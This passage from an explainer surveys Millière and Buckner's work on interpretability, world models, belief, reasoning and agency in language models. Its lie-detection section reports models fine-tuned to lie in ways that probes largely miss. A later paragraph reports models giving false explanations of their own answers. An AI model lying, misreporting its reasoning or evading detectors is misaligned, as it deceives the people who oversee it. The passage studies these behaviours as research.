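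In the 2026 article, Millière and Buckner treat this as a diagnostic and no longer as a test of whether something is a representation. Calling the value *wrong* assumes that the state was supposed to indicate the subject's number. Their example is a state in a frog's brain that flies trigger and bees occasionally trigger too. The state is mistaken about bees only if its function is to detect flies. Otherwise it correctly indicates "fly or bee". Intervening on the frog's brain can't show which function the state has, so a theory has to specify it, for instance one that appeals to evolution or learning.

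Training gives representations of grammar a plausible function, since a model that tracks whether a subject is singular or plural predicts verbs better. Representations of apples or cities may have to get their function from training on human feedback, as in Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument.

### Putting France into a prompt about Germany

Activation patching helps to locate the information that a model uses. Millière and Buckner explain it with two prompts:

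1. Researchers give the model "The capital of France is" and save the activations of all its components. The model answers "Paris".
2. They give it "The capital of Germany is", and it answers "Berlin".
3. They run the Germany prompt again, but replace the activations of one component with the ones they saved from the France prompt.

If "Paris" becomes much more probable in the third run, the component carries information that affects the answer. Researchers repeat the third run for other components to find which ones affect the answer. Many of these are attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one token's position to another's.

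A single patch doesn't show whether the component carries the country or already carries the answer. Patching the component into "The main language of Germany is" could distinguish the two, because a component that carries the country should push the model toward "French" and one that carries the answer should push it toward "Paris".

A circuit is a group of components that together produce some behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find circuits and work out, step by step, what they compute.

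### Copying a pattern, adding on a clock

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues described one of the best-known circuits. Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more probable as the next token. The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers. At the position of "sat", the earlier head stores the fact that the previous token was "cat". At the second "cat", the later head, called an induction head, attends to the position where the stored previous token is "cat". The token at that position is "sat", so the head raises the probability of "sat".

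This is a kind of lookup, but it searches the prompt rather than the training text. It works on repeated sequences of random tokens, which the network could not have memorised. Blockhead has only its stored replies, so it would have none to return for these sequences.

Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network that learned arithmetic. They trained small transformers on modular addition, in which totals wrap round as hours do on a clock. The networks used a prime number in place of 12, but a clock shows the method. Each hour corresponds to a turn of 30°. To add 8 and 7, the network would turn 240° and then 210°, which makes 450°, or one full circle and 90°. It then tests every possible answer by turning back. Turning back 3 hours leaves 0°, and turning back 4 leaves −30°, so 3 gets the highest score. In general, for numbers a and b and modulus P, the score of a candidate c rises and falls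 with

cos(2π(a + b − c)/P),

which is largest when c is the correct answer.

People don't usually add by composing rotations, but Millière and Rathkopf say that this shouldn't count against the network. They call the assumption that only a human method shows real competence "mechanistic chauvinism", and care instead about whether the method is general.

The network didn't begin with this method. Millière and Buckner report three phases of training:

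- **Memorisation.** The network stores the answers to its training sums. It does well on those and badly on new ones.
- **Circuit formation.** The rotation method develops gradually, but scores on new sums stay low because the memorised answers interfere.
- **Cleanup.** Weight decay, a training technique that keeps shrinking the weights, removes the memorised answers. Scores on new sums rise abruptly.

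In the second phase, the network already had a working method for addition but still failed the test, which makes it one of the clearest cases of competence without performance. Someone who saw only the test scores would think it suddenly learned to add in the third phase.

The first phase is what the lookup-table view predicts. The later phases show that a transformer can replace a table with a general procedure, so the architecture doesn't confine it to stored answers. But these were small networks learning one task, and the sudden improvement depends on limited training data and regularization such as weight decay. The result doesn't show that GPT-4 adds this way, or that it has gone through a similar change on any other task.

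### A game board inside a network

Similar methods can test for a world model, an internal representation that mirrors the structure of some domain and guides the output. Part I had only behavioural evidence on whether GPT-4 has one. Ruoyao Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a text game written in Python about an everyday task, such as building a campfire, and asked it to write a game about a different task. Its program ran in 28% of cases, and in 57% when it could use Python's error messages to correct its code. Millière and Buckner called this very tentative evidence. A program can run and still simulate the task incorrectly, and nobody outside OpenAI could check what GPT-4 represented while writing it.

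In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues used a much simpler world, the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on the written moves of championship and computer-generated games. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy. Probes could read from its activations which squares were black, white or empty. When Li and colleagues changed the activations to match a different position, the predicted moves changed accordingly.

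Li and colleagues needed nonlinear probes, which suggested that the network encoded the board in some complicated way. Nanda and colleagues soon found a simpler explanation. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and it encodes each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, so a black disc is the current player's on one move and the opponent's on the next. The earlier probes had to be nonlinear because they classified discs by color. When Nanda and colleagues trained probes to classify discs as the current player's or the opponent's, linear ones were enough, and the researchers could alter a square in the network's encoding by adding a vector to the activations.

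Dean Hazineh and colleagues found that the middle layers of deeper versions used the board representation, but shallow versions did not. The pond analogy applies to the shallow versions.

In the 2026 article, Millière and Buckner say that Othello-GPT appears to have a world model in a minimal sense, because its internal states mirror the board and its success depends on them. They doubt that it meets two stronger standards. Later research found no single consistent algorithm for working out the board. Othello-GPT seems to rely on a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that sometimes conflict but together usually produce the right answer. There is also no evidence that it plays out future moves to choose the best one. Erik Jenner and colleagues found that a transformer trained on chess does look several moves ahead, so the lack of planning may be specific to Othello-GPT.

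Findings from a model trained on a board game may not carry over to one trained on ordinary text. Millière and Buckner note that the text would have to contain enough information about the world, and that the pressure to predict tokens would have to be strong enough to make the model learn a world model. Networks often learn shortcuts instead when those work well enough.

The closest experiment they describe that uses ordinary language is a 2021 study by Belinda Li and colleagues. Li's team used language models further trained on stories about pouring coloured liquids between beakers. In one story the first beaker was emptied, and in another the second was. The researchers combined activations from both stories so that the result implied two empty beakers, which neither story described. The model's continuations fitted this situation more often than continuations from either story alone,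 though not always. The same procedure failed on a network with random weights, so the procedure alone didn't produce the result. The evidence still covers only simple objects in a narrow setting.

In Part II, Millière and Buckner wrote that interventions on the most capable models were "sorely lacking" in 2024. By May 2026 there was some evidence that full-size language models plan moves in text-based games and anticipate later tokens. When Millière and Buckner finished the 2026 article, it was still controversial whether these models have internal structures that mirror the real world and rely on them, as Othello-GPT relies on its internal representation of the board.

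### How closely an algorithm fits

A finding like the bag of heuristics raises the question of when researchers may say that a network "implements" an algorithm. Millière and Buckner answer with causal abstraction, a framework that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed. Researchers match each variable in a proposed algorithm to a group of units in the network. They then make corresponding changes to the variables and the units, and check whether the algorithm and the network produce matching results.

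Suppose researchers propose that a network adds three numbers by computing s, the sum of the first two, and then adding the third. They run the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6. They then take the activations of the units that supposedly hold s from the second run, where s is 9, and put them into the first run. Under the proposed algorithm, the result should be 9 + 3 = 12. If the network gives 12, the swap counts as a match. The proportion of matches over many such swaps measures how well the algorithm fits the network, and at 100% the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network.

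Real networks rarely fit that well. In the 2026 article, Millière and Buckner say that an approximate fit can still be useful if it predicts how the network will respond to new inputs and interventions. That seems right, although good average accuracy could hide failures on one kind of input, as it can on a benchmark.

Looking inside a language model requires access to its activations. Companies such as OpenAI and Google treat their training data and methods as trade secrets and keep the weights of their best models private. Outside researchers can prompt such a model but can't patch its activations, and they may be unable to repeat an experiment on the same version. Millière and Buckner compare the published reports of GPT-4's abilities to the anecdotes about clever animals that misled early comparative psychologists. Academic researchers have mostly studied smaller, open models, and their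 results may not apply to larger ones if some abilities appear only at great scale.

### Partial models of people

Part II ends with the question of what language models could reveal about the human mind. Some writers call the models an "alien intelligence". Millière and Buckner object that the phrase assumes intelligence on the basis of behaviour and lets people avoid asking how that behaviour comes about.

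They propose as a middle ground that language models are "inefficient but useful tools" for working out some of the processes by which people produce language. Several studies have found that the activations of some transformers predict activity in the brain's language areas well. These results fit the proposal, but they are correlational, like those of a successful probe, and don't show that brains and transformers perform the same computations.

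Millière and Buckner consider it far-fetched to treat a language model as a model of the whole mind, or of how people learn. They judge that, as of 2024, language models needed far more text than people do and were less consistent on unfamiliar problems. They attribute this partly to the models' lack of separate systems for functions such as perception, memory and long-term planning, which help keep human thought consistent.

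Millière and Buckner describe even the middle ground as speculative, partly because swapping activations often gives some support to several interpretations of the same network, which can contradict each other. They say researchers need a further argument before concluding that the best-supported interpretation is correct.

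## The 2026 article on belief, reasoning and consciousness

Millière and Buckner published an article in *Philosophy Compass* to replace their two preprints. The journal accepted it on 18 May 2026. The article has separate sections on belief and reasoning, and ends with agency and consciousness. It leaves out Part I's history of language processing and discussion of whether models could add to human culture.

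Other publications cover some of these subjects in more detail. Millière and Buckner's chapter on intervening in neural networks is in Piccinini's collection *Neurocognitive Foundations of Mind*, and Millière's chapter on syntax is in *The Oxford Handbook of the Philosophy of Linguistics*. At least seven of the papers Millière and Buckner cite appeared in the journal *Inquiry*, including Pepp's on reference and one by Butlin on agency. In December 2025 Buckner helped to organise a workshop called *Philosophy of AI in the Era of Large Language Models* at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The workshop's page lists eight speakers, including Chalmers, Pavlick and Millière, who had all taken part in the 2023 conference.

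### From answering a question to having beliefs

Most people would say that ChatGPT answers them when they ask it for the capital of France. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, use this observation to argue for machine minds. They argue that we reliably recognise when people are answering a question, and that we are entitled to rely on the same ability with a model. Since answering a question requires having beliefs about it and intending to reply, they conclude that whatever justifies us in saying that ChatGPT answered also justifies us in crediting it with beliefs and intentions.

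The article rejects two common objections as fallacies. The first is that a model is "just" autocomplete, which is close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. A van Gogh is pigment suspended in oil, but it is also a work of art. The second is that a model's strange mistakes show it has no mind. Children also make things up and give irrelevant answers, but nobody concludes from this that they have no thoughts.

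Blockhead is a harder case for Cappelen and Dever. It too would reply "Paris", and anyone who didn't know about its stored replies would say that it had answered. They could say that this justification is only initial, and that we lose it when we discover the lookup table. But then what happens inside a system matters, and a conversation with ChatGPT provides only part of the evidence. That would be in tension with their claim that mechanistic interpretability can't help us discover a model's mental states.

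Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious. They find good evidence that models have internal representations. They also examine whether models have robust dispositions to act, and find some suggestive behaviour in game-theoretic settings but call the data inconclusive. Millière and Buckner add that a model's answers can change with the wording of the prompt, which is hard to reconcile with settled beliefs.

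The amount of evidence needed also depends on what a belief is. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) compares two versions of functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system. One version takes the role from the scientific psychology of humans, and may exclude machines because they are built so differently from us. The other, from the philosopher David Lewis, takes the role from everyday truisms about belief and desire. Software agents that store their plans and information as ordinary sentences are designed to behave as those truisms describe, so they can have beliefs on Lewis's version.

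### A log of a model's thoughts

Beliefs and desires are attitudes to propositions, such as the proposition that it is hot outside. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) tries to avoid the dispute about minds by suggesting a search for "generalized" versions of these attitudes, which don't require a mind. Even a thermostat has these, because it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Chalmers's long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of the most relevant attitudes in an AI system.

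Knowing which concepts are active in a network wouldn't be enough to produce such a log. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers would also have to distinguish a goal from a prediction or a supposition. Chalmers says current methods are a long way from combining concepts into propositions, and published work doesn't clearly show how networks encode such attitudes.

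Chalmers's proposal lets engineers study a model's goals without first settling whether it has a mind. But it doesn't show whether ChatGPT believes things as people do, because its notion of belief also covers thermostats. Chalmers thinks that there are several notions of belief and that part of the dispute is therefore about words. He also addresses the worry that a model's answers on a subject can change with the prompt. Such a model may lack a stable belief on that subject, as people sometimes do, and still have beliefs about other things.

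### What a belief detector would have to find

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four conditions for an internal state to count as belief-like. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is accuracy. On questions the model should be able to answer, the state should usually match the truth, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model succeeds. The second is coherence. A state that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change how it is marked. Uniformity requires the same method of reading the state to work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this condition on practical grounds. A model might track truth in a different way for each subject, but then researchers couldn't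 read its beliefs on a subject they hadn't already studied.

The last condition, use, requires the model to rely on the state when it produces text. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. Researchers could shift its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false" and see whether it recommends a newspaper instead. Use is generally harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. A model that represents a subject as plural should produce a plural verb, but a belief alone doesn't predict what the model will write, because a true belief is as useful for deceiving someone as for informing them.

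An earlier experiment shows how a probe can seem accurate but fail on coherence. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Their 6,084 statements, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat", covered six subjects. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes for Meta's LLaMA 30b and tested them on subjects left out of training. They then negated some of the test statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover probes on three layers of the model.

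| Subject of the test | Ordinary statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0–82.6% | 37.3–40.8% | 52.6–60.1% |
| Companies | 72.2–76.6% | 43.1–55.5% | 56.7–62.9% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score 50%. Five of the six probes without extra training scored lower. A probe that ignored "not" completely would have scored about 18% on the negated facts, so these probes seem to have partly ignored it. The extra training helped only a little, even though it included the test statements without "not" and negated statements about the other subject.

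The failure counts against the probes, but LLaMA might still represent truth somewhere they missed. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more negated examples would probably produce better probes. They see a deeper problem in the training data, which must consist of statements whose truth is settled. Among those statements, the true ones are largely the ones that are easy to verify online or accepted by scientists. A probe could learn to detect one of these properties instead of truth, and would then mislead researchers about disputed questions, where they most want to know what the model believes. Training a probe to give coherent answers doesn't solve this, because a probe that detected what most Westerners believe would also give fairly coherent answers.

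Uniformity is also in doubt. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities differed between positively and negatively phrased ones. They call this weak evidence against uniformity, because better methods might find a more complicated pattern that works across subjects. Some statements also fit neither label. For example, a model has no good reason to believe or disbelieve that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a probe with only two classes must still assign the statement to one. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) proposes a probe with more than two classes.

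Lie detection has a similar problem with generalization. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested detectors on models prompted to lie and on 13 models fine-tuned to lie. Two probes and a classifier based on output probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, where guessing scores 0.50, but scored only 0.50 to 0.65 on trained lies. Perhaps the detectors had partly learned to detect an instruction to lie, which the fine-tuned models didn't need. A judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but this was partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify what the models believed.

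Measuring *how strongly* a model believes something is no easier. Millière and Buckner report Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street's objections to three methods. Asking the model for its confidence produces more text, which varies from one attempt to the next. Asking the same question many times and counting the answers gives a result that depends on the sampling settings. The third method treats the probability the model gives the next token as its confidence, but the probability of writing "Paris" isn't the same as confidence that Paris is the capital of France.

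### What counts as reasoning

On some accounts, a model without beliefs can't reason either. Paul Boghossian holds that moving from one thought to the next counts as inference only if the thinker *takes* the premises to justify the conclusion. By this standard, the case that language models reason is weak, because it depends on the disputed claim that they have beliefs.

Many philosophers and psychologists find such accounts too demanding, since they exclude unconscious reasoning and much of what animals do. Nicholas Shea draws a distinction, applicable to any computing system, between content-specific computations and those that apply the same procedure to any content. The learned habit of following "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" is content-specific, because it works only for that particular content. Concluding "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P" involves a procedure that works whatever P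 and Q are about.

Philosophers disagree about what else reasoning requires. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum describe a kind of inference that needs representations structured like sentences and a rule that preserves truth. Buckner's account is looser and is meant to include animals, which may reason with mental maps and rules of thumb. To meet it, a language model would have to be guided by general procedures that respond to the structure of its input. Recalling memorised pairs of inputs and outputs wouldn't count.

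### Teaching a network to follow variables

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), Wu, Geiger and Millière tested whether a transformer could learn such a procedure. They trained a small transformer, with 37.8 million parameters, on 450,000 short programs. In each program, 16 lines set a variable equal to a digit or to another variable, and a last line named the variable whose value the network had to give. If the program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q, and the last line names z, the answer is 8. The network had to follow chains of up to four steps and ignore irrelevant lines.

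During the first 800 training steps, the network learned only that the answer was a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% as it began often giving the number on the first or second line. This shortcut worked surprisingly well because long chains tended to begin near the top of the program. Later in training, accuracy rose above 99.9% on programs the network hadn't been trained on.

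Wu and colleagues used activation patching to find out how. They took the replacement activations from a copy of each program with a different starting number, such as b = 3. When the shortcuts didn't apply, the value moved along the chain. Attention heads, mainly in layers 6 and 7, carried it from "b = 8" to "q = b", and heads in later layers carried it further. The network also encoded variable names and values separately. Swapping only the small set of components that encoded the number had the predicted effect 92% of the time, compared with 87% for those that encoded the variable's name.

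The network kept its first-line shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, the early layers usually moved the value straight to the end of the program, without passing it along the chain. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network built its general method on top of the earlier shortcuts. The network that learned modular addition, by contrast, lost its memorised answers. But Wu and colleagues' evidence supports their conclusion better for the first-line shortcut than for the second-line one, which the network used only early in training.

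Millière and Buckner call the final method a clear case of computation that doesn't depend on content. But the first-line shortcut doesn't depend on content either, since the network would give the first number whether it was 3 or 8. The shortcut ignores how the lines are connected, and responding to that structure seems more important for reasoning than ignoring content.

The experiment also gives some support to the second horn of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, since keeping track of variables is a basic operation of classical symbolic systems. But it doesn't show that the network has a general rule for chains of any length. The test programs had chains of the same lengths as the training programs, and a network that uses additional layers for additional steps will run out of them if the chain is long enough. In some four-step programs, the patching experiments could trace the value only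 partway along the chain.

### Believable conclusions and written steps

Full-size language models mix general procedures with associations. Geonhee Kim and colleagues found a circuit for syllogisms that worked regardless of content, but other parts of the model could override it when the conclusion conflicted with what the model had learned about the world.

People are also swayed by content when they judge arguments. "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, but its true conclusion makes it tempting to accept. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that language models, like people, reasoned more accurately when the believable answer was also the logical one. The models were also less confident on problems that took people longer. These findings make it hard to argue that being swayed by content shows a model can't reason, since people would fail the same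 test. They are weaker evidence that models and people reason in the same way, because models could have picked up the bias from the human-written text they learn from.

Developers now train many models to write out intermediate steps before answering. This makes the models better at reasoning tasks, and lets them solve some step-by-step problems that a transformer can't solve in a single pass. But the steps may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. Millière and Buckner cite work by Subbarao Kambhampati, Kaya Stechly and colleagues in which the validity of the steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was right. Some models even did better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps. Chalmers cites a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who found that models often gave false explanations of their own answers.

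When a person works through a proof on paper, each line depends on the lines before it. A model's written steps may help for another reason, for instance because writing more tokens gives it more computation. To find out whether a step mattered, researchers would have to change it and see whether the answer changed.

### Agents that may not be conscious

Language models can now operate as parts of larger systems with tools, memory and databases, which developers call agents. Patrick Butlin argues that a system really is an agent if it can learn to choose actions because they help it reach a goal over several steps. Butlin calls this sensitivity to "instrumental value". Millière and Buckner think many of these systems arguably qualify. To have desires, on Butlin's account, a system must also use its goals in practical reasoning and must have acquired a coherent set of them through learning.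 Most of these systems don't meet this standard because designers specify their goals.

Leonard Dung treats agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions. In 2024 Dung rated language models low on autonomy, because they wait for prompts, and low on efficacy, because they don't act directly on the physical world. The efficacy rating seems too low for a system with tools, which can delete a file or send a message without a body.

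An agent in Butlin's sense needn't be conscious. In a survey that Millière and Buckner cite, 67% of US adults attributed at least some consciousness to ChatGPT, and more frequent users attributed more. Researchers who study consciousness are mostly doubtful. In 2023 Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up a list of "indicator properties" from scientific theories of consciousness and checked AI systems against it. The properties include recurrent processing, in which signals feed back into earlier stages, and a global workspace, which makes information from specialised modules available to the whole system. Butlin and his colleagues concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barriers to building one with these properties.

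That conclusion may not hold for long. Jonas Geiping's network already passes its state through the same layers repeatedly, although this may not be the kind of feedback the theories require. Chalmers has suggested that within a decade developers could extend language models with senses, bodies, recurrence, a global workspace and unified agency.

The biological objection would still apply after all of these additions. Anil Seth, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao argue in different ways that consciousness may depend on the fine-grained workings of living things. In brains, the processes that handle information are bound up with metabolism and with keeping the organism alive, and that combination may be impossible to reproduce in silicon. If they are right, a machine could have every property on the list and not be conscious. Looking for more indicators can't settle this disagreement, which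 is about whether the indicators are evidence of consciousness in something that isn't alive.

### Adding to what people know

The 2026 article leaves out the section in which Millière and Buckner asked whether language models could take part in cumulative culture. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares human culture to a ratchet, because each generation starts from what the previous one achieved. Chimpanzees also learn from each other, but on Tomasello's account they don't build on earlier discoveries in this way.

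To take part, a model would have to solve problems unlike those in its training text and explain what was new about its solutions so that others could build on them. Millière and Buckner doubted in January 2024 that models could do either reliably, and thought that the necessary advances "might lie beyond the reach of current architectures". The game-playing system AlphaZero had found new strategies in chess and Go, but people had to work out for themselves what those strategies were.

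The first doubt has since weakened. In the 2026 article, Millière and Buckner report that language models are increasingly good at advanced mathematics competition problems, which require a valid proof. They cite a version of Google's Gemini that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Solving such a problem doesn't add to what people know, because the people who set it already know a solution. Proving an open problem does add new knowledge, and other researchers can build on the proof once they understand it.

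The second doubt is harder to assess. A proof gives reasons for its conclusion, so it explains far more than AlphaZero's moves did. But people could understand a proof even if the system that produced it couldn't say which ideas in the proof were new or why they mattered.
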